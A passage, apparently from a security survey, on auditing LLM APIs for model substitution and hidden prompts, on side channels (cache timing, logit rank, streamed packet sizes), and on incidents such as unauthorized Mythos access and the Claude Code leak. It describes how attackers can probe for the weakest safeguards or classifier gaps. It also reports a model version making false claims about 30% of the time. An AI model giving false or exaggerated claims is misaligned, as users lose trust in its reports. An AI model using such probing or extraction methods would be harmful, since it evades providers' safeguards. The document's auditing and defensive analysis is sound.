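
where E is an average over random answers, and the test averages the result over prompts. If both sources have the same distribution, answers overlap as much across the sources as within them, and the terms cancel. For a one-token answer that is "yes" with probability p from one source and q from the other, and otherwise "no", counting matching tokens gives 2(p − q)². Rates of 50% and 70% give 0.08.

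To find the p-value, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and recalculate the statistic after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a value at least as large as the original.

Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, using models they had altered by quantization (storing the weights less precisely) or by watermarking the output. The median power, or chance of detecting the alteration, was 77.4%. They could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from the way the model continued Wikipedia articles, so special training for one group of users may show in answers on unrelated subjects. In the summer of 2024, they audited 31 commercial endpoints and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights.

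The MMD test is sensitive to trivial changes because it compares characters by position. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that one service left out the space at the start of each answer. The missing space alone made the MMD test reject equality every time, and the rejection rate fell to about 21% when they put the space back.

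Their own test takes one answer per prompt from the API and 100 from a copy of the model on the auditor's machine. It scores each answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens stood, on average and on a logarithmic scale. The API's answer then gets a rank r between 0 and 1 among the local ones. If both sides run the same model in the same way, r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Across n prompts, with the ranks sorted from smallest to largest, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from even spacing:

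ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]².

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to an altered model from 0% to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. For hidden system prompts that told the model to drop its safeguards, the average was between 0.86 and 0.90. It was between 0.39 and 0.64 for models stored at 4 bits per weight, and at most 0.13 at 8 bits, so the test mostly missed the milder compression. Hidden instructions can therefore be easier to detect than a compressed copy of the same model.

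This test requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT models. *DiFR* (2025) points out another limit: this test and MMD both check only whether answers fit the reference model's distribution. Neither fixes the random seed, so an auditor can't check an answer against the particular tokens the reference model should have drawn.

### Identifying the model behind an answer

A customer who finds a difference can try to identify which model is answering with LLMmap, a tool from 2024. It sends a fixed set of questions, turns the replies into a list of numbers and finds the closest match in a database of known models.

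Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used LLMmap to investigate "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models in places where the providers don't offer them. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 (45.8%) to a model other than the one advertised. At two services, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

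To check their tools, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints whose real models they knew. LLMmap was right in 96% of its decisions and the MMD test in 88%. LLMmap wrongly flagged only 3% of honest cases in this check, but *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine endpoints. At that error rate, several of the 11 mismatches could be false alarms. LLMmap also always finds a closest match, even if the real model is missing from its database.

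Identifying the model correctly doesn't guarantee the right behaviour either. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, yet the model's accuracy on a medical exam was about 37% at those services, compared with 84% through Google's own API. At one service, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 percentage points below the official version on a mathematics competition, but LLMmap still identified the model correctly, and the MMD test found no significant difference on the same competition.

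Fang and colleagues identify models by what they almost know. Most models give the same answers about common facts, and give inconsistent answers about very obscure ones. Between these extremes are questions to which a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, that other models seldom repeat. Their method, KBF, has the genuine model propose obscure numerical facts and keeps the questions that it answers consistently. It then asks those questions again to see how often the genuine model contradicts itself, and takes an upper 99% confidence bound on that rate, p₀. If the endpoint under test gives n valid answers and k of them disagree with the stored ones, the p-value is

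Pr(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 224 questions, and the model contradicted itself on 1.3% of them, or about three. The upper bound is then about 4.4%, or roughly ten questions. One reseller's "Sonnet 4.6" disagreed on 13.4%, or about 30 questions, which is far above the bound. Another disagreed on 5.4%, or about 12, which is slightly above the bound but unremarkable.

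Across 16 commercial models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a cheaper model or one in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine endpoints, or in 28 more in September 2026. If those tests were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 resellers' endpoints, six of them sold as Claude models. Seven resellers offered the same Claude models at two prices. The cheaper version of Opus 4.6 failed the test at five of them, and the more expensive version failed at one. Customers who paid the lower price often seem to have received something other than the model advertised.

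*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that dishonest providers may make detection harder by recognising test questions, or by mixing answers from the advertised model with answers from another. In simulations of such mixing, an extended version of KBF reached a 95% detection rate once the other model handled 15% to 34% of requests if it was much cheaper than the advertised one, or 22% to 55% if the two were in the same price class.

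### From a difference to its cause

Fang and colleagues also tested five genuine models while varying the role in the system prompt, the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and whether the model received retrieved documents. The MMD test flagged 29 of these 30 endpoints and KBF flagged none, though both caught all 60 substitutions. The 29 flags are false alarms for a customer who only wants to know whether the model is genuine. An auditor looking for hidden instructions would count many of them as successes, because the answers did come from a different distribution.

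A significant result therefore shows that the two sides differ under the tested prompts and settings. The cause could be another model, a system prompt, a classifier or a formatting bug. Zhang and colleagues treat even a fingerprint match as evidence of substitution rather than proof, and draw no conclusion about the seller's intent.

An auditor can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. For example, they could supply Anthropic's published app prompt through the API and repeat the comparison with the app. If most of the difference disappeared, the prompt would be the likely explanation. To find out whether an interface is stricter about sensitive topics in particular, the auditor could measure the gap between interfaces on harmless prompts and subtract it from the gap on sensitive ones. If the provider discloses the model name in the response or the request logs, the auditor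 can use it to confirm whether a fallback took place.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. If 300 randomly chosen prompts produce no difference, up to about 1% of such prompts could still produce one. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of requests. At that rate, an auditor would have needed about 10,000 ordinary requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, and would then have had to recognise that the answer was worse than it should have been. KBF's questions about obscure numbers would probably never trigger a cyber classifier, so an endpoint could pass that audit and still send every security question to a weaker model.

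### The same test in different hands

Auditors use these comparisons to check whether a provider treats people as it claims to, and customers use them to check whether they are getting what they paid for. An attacker can use them to find the account type or interface with the weakest safeguards, or wording that a classifier misses.

How much an attacker gains from finding a difference depends on which services they are already allowed to use. If a website refuses a request that the API answers, anyone with an API key can switch to the API. But if only Daybreak Red customers get an answer, knowing this doesn't get an outsider past the entitlement check. An outsider also needs an approved account, or someone who has one, to collect the privileged answers for comparison. Without either, they can still compare two ordinary accounts, or one account before and after an update.

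An auditor who accuses a company of treating users unequally must test enough prompts to rule out chance, but an attacker may need only one answer that works.

Providers can run the same comparisons across their own interfaces before outsiders do, and they can also look up the cause of any difference they find. Monitoring for probes will not catch everyone. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to work with ordinary-looking questions so that a dishonest seller could not recognise an audit, and attackers can use ordinary-looking questions too.

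## Leaks through timing, shared caches and token probabilities

An outsider who can't collect a tier's answers may still learn about the tier from signals such as response times, token counts and, on some APIs, the probability of each token. If privileged and ordinary users share a server, these signals can depend on what the privileged users did, so noninterference can fail even if every entitlement check works.

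### Shared prompt caches

A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. The server can store the intermediate results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, which is called prompt caching. Reuse leaves the answer essentially unchanged but shortens the wait. *Mirage* (2026) divides the time for an answer of N tokens into

time to first token + the sum of the N − 1 gaps between tokens,

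and a cache hit mainly reduces the time to first token.

If customers share a cache, an outsider can use it to check a guess about another customer's prompt. Suppose an approved security firm begins every request with the same long, confidential instructions, and an outsider sends what may be a copy of them from an ordinary account. An unusually quick first token suggests that somebody has recently sent the same text, so the copy is probably genuine and in use. The stored results depend on the model's weights, so the outsider has to use the same model as the firm, which is possible where tiers differ only in their safeguards.

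Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 API providers for such sharing in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the team measured the time to first token. For comparison, they also timed new random prompts. They took 250 measurements of each kind and required a p-value below one in a hundred million.

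They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated accounts. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared a cache only within an organisation, as did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

This leak occurred in deployed services, but Gu and colleagues did not read anyone else's prompts. They could only confirm text they already had, and the test became less accurate as the matching text got shorter. They failed to reconstruct unknown prompts token by token because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. They did learn that in OpenAI's embedding model, each token's results depend only on earlier tokens, which the company had not disclosed. Otherwise, the model could not have reused cached results for prompts with different endings.

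At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues notified them, and OpenAI stopped cache sharing between organisations. Sharing within an organisation is documented behaviour, but it matters to a company whose staff have different roles, because a clerk could in principle test whether a colleague had recently sent a particular document. The researchers suggest using separate organisations for groups that should not learn about each other's work.

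### How noise affects an observer

Response times vary with network traffic and server load, so an observer has to average. Suppose the times have a standard deviation of σ, a cache hit makes the first token δ faster, and the observer takes n independent measurements with and without the hit. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level, the observer needs

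n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ².

With noise of 100 ms and a gap of 50 ms, n is about 63 measurements per condition. If the provider adds random delays that double the noise to 200 ms, n rises to about 251. At one request per second, the observer then needs a little over eight minutes to measure both conditions, instead of about two.

Noise therefore slows the observer down without removing the signal. To make the observer need a million measurements per condition, the provider would have to raise the noise to about 12.6 seconds, which would make the service unusable.

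However, repeating the measurement can be difficult because the observer's own request puts the guessed text into the cache, so a second attempt may be fast whether or not anybody else sent it. Gu and colleagues met this obstacle, among others, and it seems to help a provider that adds noise.

### Why hiding the fast answer is not enough

In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found a way to measure a single cache hit many times. They ran the serving programs vLLM and SGLang on their own machines, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

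These programs handle waiting requests in order of arrival and never pause while work remains. When a cache hit shortens the work for one request, every request behind it finishes earlier by the same amount. On an otherwise idle server, a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 ms earlier. An attacker can therefore detect a hit by timing their own unrelated requests in the same queue, without measuring the response time of the guessed text.

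Sun and Xiao measured success as the probability of answering "cached" when the text was cached, minus the probability of answering "cached" when it was not. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. They replayed a public record of real traffic at up to half the server's capacity. For texts of 256 tokens or more, one attempt scored at least 0.98. A test based on the response time of the guessed text itself scored at most 0.19 for a text of 1,024 tokens under load.

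This defeats Gu and colleagues' suggested mitigation of delaying each cache hit until it looks like a miss. Random delays did little better. An earlier proposal reported that 20 ms of noise was enough in a simulation, but with that noise the attack still scored above 0.98 under load. On an idle server, Sun and Xiao had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the set-up, to reduce the score to 0.1.

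Sun and Xiao also tested CacheSolidarity, a defence that records who stored each piece of text and cuts short later reuse by other accounts. The attack detected the first reuse with a score of about 0.98, and the ownership records gave it a new signal, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98.

They then proved a general limit. Suppose k other accounts wrote a shared text, and a defence keeps the total variation distance between what an observer sees with and without that text to at most ε. A customer within ordinary rate limits can then gain at most an amount of order kε from the other accounts having written it, because the customer can observe a faster answer. If nothing leaks, ε is 0 and the customer gains nothing, so the provider can still save computing but can't pass the saving on to customers.

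The attack works only while the text is still in the cache, and at high load the server had often discarded it. The attacker also needs a good guess. In these tests, the false-positive rate could have been as high as 0.61%. If only one guess in 1,000 were really in the cache, as few as 14% of the positive results would be correct. The method is therefore better for confirming a specific suspicion than for searching at random.

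The size of the signal on other systems is still unsettled. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that larger models leak more through cache timing, but Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship between leakage and model size.

### Relays that merge their customers

Providers can avoid the problem by not sharing caches between customers. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace. This protects only customers the provider can tell apart. Many developers buy access through a relay such as OpenRouter, which forwards their requests to several providers. If the relay sends all the requests with the same provider key, the provider treats those developers as one customer.

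The team tested this with pairs of their own accounts. The first account sent a long random text, the second sent the same text, the first sent it again, and the second sent something unrelated. Providers report how many input tokens came from the cache, so the researchers did not need to time anything. In one test, the cached token counts for the four requests were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0, so the second account had used cache entries created by the first.

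Five open-source relay programs all leaked this way with both OpenAI and Anthropic models when their customers shared a key. None of them ties a customer to a particular provider key by default.

The leak also existed in deployed services. The researchers took 28 model names from OpenRouter's rankings for the week to 1 August 2026 and found cache reads across accounts for 12 of them. One name showed none on the tested route, 11 gave inconclusive results and four were not tested. On one route, all five trials leaked with OpenRouter's own keys, and none of five leaked when each customer supplied a separate key. Other things changed along with the key, but the result is strong evidence that the provider was not sharing its cache with everyone.

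On one production relay, Sun and colleagues also recovered a sequence they had not given to the scoring program. The sequence had eight positions with four possible words at each, or 65,536 combinations. The program got all eight right, and the experiment took 258 requests, including controls. But the four candidate words were known in advance. With 2,048 candidates at each position, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests. The team found no stable way to extract arbitrary text from a production service.

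A relay can't easily solve the problem by giving every customer a separate provider account. Anthropic limits an organisation to 100 workspaces, and OpenAI does not sell additional organisations through self-service. A relay could instead attach a separate cache label to each customer's requests, but in August no provider in the study promised to enforce such labels as a security boundary. Someone could therefore still confirm a known text through a relay on many routes in 2026.

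### What token probabilities reveal

Some APIs have returned the probabilities of several possible next tokens along with the token the model chose. In 2024, researchers showed how to work out a model's hidden width from these probabilities. Hidden width is the number of values the model passes to its final layer, and it roughly indicates the model's size.

Let h be the hidden width and g(p) the list of h values that the model computes from prompt p. The final layer multiplies this list by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary and h columns. The result is a list of l scores, called logits:

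z = W g(p).

Every possible logit vector z is a linear combination of the h columns of W, so the logits stay within a space of at most h dimensions no matter how many prompts a user sends, even though each vector has l entries. In early Llama models, l was 32,000 and h was between 4,096 and 8,192.

The model converts the logits into probabilities, but this does not hide the limit. The logarithm of the probability of token i is zᵢ − c, where c depends on the prompt and is the same for every token. Subtracting the value for token 1 removes c:

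log pᵢ − log p₁ = zᵢ − z₁ = (wᵢ − w₁) · g(p),

where wᵢ is row i of W. The differences are again a fixed matrix multiplied by the h values in g(p), so they too span at most h dimensions. If h were 2, any three lists of differences would be linearly dependent, even if each had thousands of entries.

An observer can collect these lists for more than h prompts, put them in a matrix and find its rank, the number of linearly independent rows. The rank can't exceed h and normally equals it. Rounding errors distort the computed rank, so the observer looks for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction.

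Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on open models. For one with a width of 2,048, the number of significant singular values stopped growing at 2,048. They then applied it to OpenAI's deployed models. The API returned only a few of the highest token probabilities, but it let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, so the team could assemble complete lists from many requests.

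They found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage. For less than $20, they also recovered the final matrix of both models, up to a change of coordinates that no observer can determine. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost less than $200. Gu and colleagues credit Matthew Finlayson and colleagues with showing, also in 2024, that these outputs leak the same kind of information.

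OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The underlying mathematics has not changed, so the leak can return wherever a service provides enough probabilities. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits so that nobody can estimate the rank accurately, but the changes must be small enough not to spoil the answers.

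The final matrix is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run it, but the same geometry could reveal a silent fallback. Once a customer has mapped the space for one model, probabilities from a different model would normally fall outside it. This method would not detect a hidden system prompt, or an adapter that leaves the final layer unchanged, because both change g(p) but not W.

### Requests processed in the same batch

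Servers usually process several customers' requests in one batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the model's sub-networks, called experts. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona et al., 2024) studies a design in which each expert selects a limited number of tokens from the whole batch and drops the rest. One user's tokens can displace someone else's, so an attacker's output may depend on another user's prompt.

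The attack requires full access to the model, control over the position of both users' text in the batch, and the ability to submit requests repeatedly alongside the same victim's text. The researchers call this a simplified setting, and an ordinary customer of a hosted model would not have these powers. A server can prevent the leak by never letting different customers' tokens compete for the same expert.

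### The size and timing of streamed answers

Most chat applications send an answer in pieces while the model is still writing it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or when it was sent. An internet provider or someone on the same wireless network can record both without an account with the AI company.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these records reveal the subject of a conversation. They sent 28 deployed models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, each up to 100 times, and 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone. Each classifier's score was its precision, the share of flagged conversations that were about money laundering, averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect score is 100%, and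 the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models.

The researchers also projected that if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper could, for the same number of models, find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. The data can't establish a false alarm rate that low. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarm on any of the 11,716 unrelated questions, the true rate could still be about one in 3,900. At that rate, the eavesdropper would average 2.6 false alarms and 0.2 correct flags for every 10,000 unrelated conversations, so about 7% of the flags would be right. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection cautiously. The main result, that the traffic reveals a good deal about the topic, does not depend on it.

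OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or did not reply. All the attack results predate the fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each piece to disguise its length, which reduced the score from 97.5% to 92.9% in a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini. Sending five tokens at a time or inserting fake packets had a similar effect on OpenAI's version of the model. The researchers judged that the padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, but better attacks could still use the remaining signal.

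The same traffic might let someone watching an approved tester's network guess which requests the safeguards had allowed, because a refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer. McDonald and Bar Or did not test this.

Speculative decoding adds another timing signal. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them together, as *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains. When the main model accepts most of them, several tokens arrive at once. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than surprising text, and the timing pattern depends on what the user asked.

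According to *Speedbumps* (2026), Carlini and Milad Nasr showed that these differences leak information about users' queries to a remote observer. Wei and colleagues used them to identify queries and, when the system drew its proposals from a document store, to learn about the store's contents. The leak from the store matters most for access control, because the store might hold documents that only some of a company's employees may read. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports over 90% accuracy in identifying queries on vLLM deployments.

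Padding each piece doesn't hide how many pieces arrive together, so a provider that uses speculative decoding also has to hide the pattern in which they arrive. It could send a fixed number of tokens at fixed intervals, but this would make fast answers slower.

### Records of which model answered

A router that chooses a model for each request can leak information through ordinary business records. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) examines how much the choice of model reveals about sensitive topics, beyond what message length already shows, to an observer who reads these records but never sees the text. The observer might be an employee with access to logs of each request's model and message length, or someone in the finance department who sees only totals for each period. The paper assumes that the observer knows the true topics for some users and can learn from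 those examples. An insider could only approximate that knowledge.

Safety routing could make such records more revealing. A request to Fable 5 that falls back to Opus 4.8 is probably about one of a few subjects, so somebody who sees one employee's requests fall back every day could reasonably suspect that the employee is asking about security or biology. Users benefit from knowing which model answered them, but a company doesn't have to show the same detail to everyone who can see the bill. Reporting only monthly totals for each team would hide individual requests, although the totals for a team of one or two people could still reveal whose requests fell back.

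## Guessable names, stolen credentials and shipped code

Outsiders can learn something about a privileged path by timing responses or reading billing records, but that doesn't let them use it. In the best-known case of outsiders using a restricted model, the group said it needed only a contractor's existing access and a correct guess.

### The Discord group and Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's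 *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's account of how the group gained access. The group belonged to a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other sites for details that AI companies have left unsecured. One person already had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that Bloomberg did not name. The group then made "an educated guess about the model's online location", based on the format Anthropic had used for other models.

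The source said that a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers train their models, had revealed that format. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the attackers got in through a compromised open-source tool, LiteLLM, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. So a fault in one supplier's software may have helped outsiders find a model in another supplier's environment.

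Bloomberg's source also said that the group had sent Mythos no cybersecurity prompts and had instead asked for things like simple websites, to avoid detection. The source claimed access to many other unreleased Anthropic models too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published.

In a statement that Reuters (2026) carried on 21 April, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. The statement did not confirm the access itself or how the group got in. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, though the investigation was still open. The company did not publicly identify the vendor or describe the full extent of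 the exposure, as Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* pointed out.

The demonstration makes it likely that the group did use the model. The account of how it gained access rests on one person, who appears from Bloomberg's wording to be the contractor and so had reasons to describe the group as harmless. The many articles that followed mostly repeat this account, and some add to it. Hackread reports that the intruders exploited shared accounts and API keys at vendors with access for penetration testing, a detail that is not in the passages of Bloomberg's article that others quoted. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, a security executive says the group reportedly just changed a model name, while The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI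 model* describes a guessed web address. Kyars (2026), in *Mythos*, reviewed the coverage and found no credible public source for the actual address, host name or model name.

### Why a correct guess should have failed

If the server checks whether the caller's account is entitled to the requested model before answering, it will refuse a caller who has only guessed the model's name.

What Bloomberg described would happen if the system checked only whether u belonged to the vendor's environment. Every account there could then use every model that the environment could reach, and an evaluator of one model would need only the names of the others to use them. Kyars thinks this is roughly what went wrong, and that someone had tied permission too loosely to the environment or to the evaluation account.

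That inference is plausible, but other faults would look the same from outside. The system may have checked each model against a list that was too broad, such as "all preview models". Or the contractor may have had approval for Mythos and shared it, though an approved evaluator would hardly have needed to guess where the model was. Anthropic or the vendor would have to add a check if there was none, shorten the list if it was too broad, or tie the approval to one person if the contractor shared it.

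It is also possible that Anthropic's check was sound but was applied to the vendor instead of the person making the request. If the vendor's platform forwarded every evaluator's request under the vendor's own credentials, Anthropic's server would receive credentials with permission to use Mythos and no information about the evaluator. Security engineers call such a platform a confused deputy, meaning a program with high permissions that someone without them induces to act on their behalf. The Next Web similarly describes the incident as a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor that held credentials.

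A refusal can also reveal that a model exists. A web server has two standard codes for refusing a request, 403 ("forbidden") and 404 ("not found"), and Kyars says a guess should have produced one or the other. If real but restricted models return 403 and invented names return 404, the group can confirm its guess without getting in. To hide the model's existence, the server has to send the same reply in both cases, after the same delay. The same requirement applies to Goguen and Meseguer's file, which must always appear not to exist.

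The unauthorized use reportedly lasted two weeks, which raises the question of how well Anthropic was monitoring the model. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the security practitioner Jake Williams argues that a company that believed its own claims about Mythos would have had excellent anomaly detection. He takes its absence as a sign that Anthropic was restricting the model mainly because it lacked computing capacity. That doesn't follow, because companies often do a poor job of guarding things they sincerely consider dangerous.

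His criticism of the monitoring is fairer. A cyber classifier would not flag a request for a simple website, and the group says it sent such requests for that reason. But Anthropic could have checked the accounts that had used Mythos against a list of approved accounts, regardless of what the requests contained. If the system granted access to a whole environment, though, there may not have been such a list.

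David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies probably had access. He is right that wider access makes leaks more likely, but that explains this case poorly. The access reportedly came through a firm that evaluated models for Anthropic, so a shorter list of Glasswing partners would not have prevented it. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but the only evidence he offered was that a Discord group had gained access.

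### The source code of Claude Code

A week before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic mistakenly published a debugging file for Claude Code, its programming assistant. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends requests to the models on Anthropic's servers. Companies usually scramble the code of such a program before they release it. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the version Anthropic released on 30 or 31 March 2026 (accounts differ) came with a source map, a file that links the scrambled code to the original.

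The file also pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage containing nearly 2,000 source files and about 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found it, and other developers copied the code more than 40,000 times. *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source* attributes the mistake to one missing line in the list of files to exclude from the release. The leak was the second of its kind in just over a year.

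The debugging file should not have been in the package, and the storage service evidently gave the archive to anyone who had its address. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with Mythos. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that Fortune first learned the model existed from details in a publicly accessible database.

The code revealed unfinished or unreleased Anthropic features, including a voice interface and Kairos, an assistant that would keep working in the background. An "undercover mode" hid the program's involvement when it contributed to public software projects. The files also named an unreleased model, Numbat, and recorded that one internal version of another model, Capybara, made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version.

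Anthropic told Axios that the release exposed no credentials or sensitive customer data. The archive also did not contain the models, which run on the company's servers. Knowing the name Numbat therefore did not let anyone use the model, provided that the server checked entitlements. Names like these help people guess a model's location, but Bloomberg's source attributed the Discord group's guess to the Mercor breach, and no published account ties it to the Claude Code files.

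### Removed code and switched-off code

Claude Code had some functions meant only for Anthropic's employees. *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands*, an analysis of the source code, describes several ways the company kept such functions from the public or turned them on and off.

A build-time switch takes effect when Anthropic turns the source code into the program that people install. The build tool replaces the switch with "true" or "false" and then deletes any code that can never run. For the public version, the employee switches become "false", so the program doesn't contain the functions behind them. A user therefore can't unlock those functions by setting the variable that marks someone as an Anthropic employee. *Inside Claude Code* likewise found unreleased features behind switches that were "false" in the published version.

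A run-time switch leaves the code in the program and controls whether that code runs. Claude Code fetches the settings for some of these switches from a service called GrowthBook when it starts, which lets Anthropic try a feature on a fraction of users or release it gradually. The user sets others through environment variables, which a program reads from the computer it runs on. One variable shortens the system prompt to almost nothing, and others turn off the model's extended thinking or limit how much text it can take in.

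| Kind of switch | When it takes effect | Who can change it afterwards | Is the switched-off code in the public program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-time | When Anthropic builds the program | Nobody, without building it again | No |
| Run-time, from the server | When the program starts | Anthropic, or a user who alters the program | Yes |
| Run-time, from the user | When the user launches the program | Any user | Yes |

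The analysis isn't fully consistent about a mode for coordinating several agents. It lists the mode as internal, and so absent from the public program, but also lists a variable that supposedly lets any user turn it on. Both can be true only if the variable has no effect in the public version. Confirming this would require testing the installed program, because the source may contain features that Anthropic didn't ship.

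Some commands were in the public program but missing from its help menu. Hiding a command this way protects it no better than hiding a model's name does. That doesn't matter for a harmless joke command, but according to the analysis, one hidden command resets internal counters for usage limits. Anyone who found it could ignore the limits if the server trusted the count on the user's machine, but not if the server kept its own count.

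Removing code at build time is much safer than hiding it, but it protects only the finished program. The leaked source came from before that step, so people could read functions that had never been on their computers. With the source, someone could in principle build a version with the employee switches on and get extra features on their own machine. Anthropic's servers still wouldn't give them employee access, unless the servers accepted the user information sent by the program without checking it.

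Reading the code may be nearly as useful as running it in some cases. In *The Claude Code Leak*, oldeucryptoboi reports that employees had the same model as everyone else but better software around it, including loops that verified the work. *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands* also lists an internal agent that checks finished tasks. Both accounts are based on the same code, and neither shows what employees used day to day. If they are right, part of the employees' advantage lay in the software's design, and permission checks can't stop a competent programmer who has read the code from building something similar around the public model. Axios similarly saw the main damage in the free engineering lesson that Anthropic had given its competitors.

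### Keys that reach too far

In 2025, an exposed API key gave outsiders a way to reach private models at xAI, the company that makes Grok. A leaked key is a simpler failure than the one Bloomberg described. Whoever finds it doesn't need a contractor, and may not need to guess names either, since many AI services list the models a key can use. Even a server that checks every request correctly can still answer, because the key is genuine.

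The damage from such a leak depends on what the key could access. Suppose a company has 60 private models and a programmer needs two of them. If the company issues a key for those two, a leak exposes two models. If it issues one key for everything, the same leak exposes all 60. The company can make keys harder to lose and quicker to expire, but it also has to decide which models each key can access.

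In 2026, Truffle Security, a company that searches for exposed credentials, reported that some publicly visible Google API keys had gained access to Gemini, Google's family of AI models, when the projects they belonged to began using it. Developers had long put such keys in the code of public web pages, for instance to display a map. Any visitor could read them, which was tolerable as long as a key mainly identified the project using the map.

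Nobody had to steal the key in that case, because it was already public when it later gained access to more services. A developer who had followed the rules for a map key could end up with a published credential for a paid AI service without changing the web page. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's default denial, an old key would have had no access to a new service until somebody deliberately granted it.

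### Missing checks on objects and functions

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that catalogues common software faults, uses the term *broken object level authorization* for a server that doesn't check whether a caller may access the object they name, such as a file or an account. In the textbook example, a customer changes the order number in a web address from 1001 to 1002 and sees a stranger's order. *Broken function level authorization* means that the server doesn't check whether the caller may perform an operation, such as an administrator's command that the ordinary menu leaves out.

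A restricted model is an object in this sense. If the contractor's account had permission to evaluate some models and the system never checked whether Mythos was one of them, the Mythos incident was the order-number fault with a much more valuable object. The source code archive is an even plainer example, since the storage service apparently did not check who was requesting it. Claude Code would have had the function-level fault if the server had accepted an employee command from anyone who sent it, but no published account shows that this happened.

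The terms fit the two key cases less well. A server that accepts a stolen xAI key has checked the caller's permission and found it valid. The Google keys also had permission, and the mistake was in how they got it. In all these cases, somebody relied on a fact about the caller that did not establish that this person was allowed to use the model: that the request came from a vendor's environment, that the caller knew an address, or that the key belonged to a certain project.

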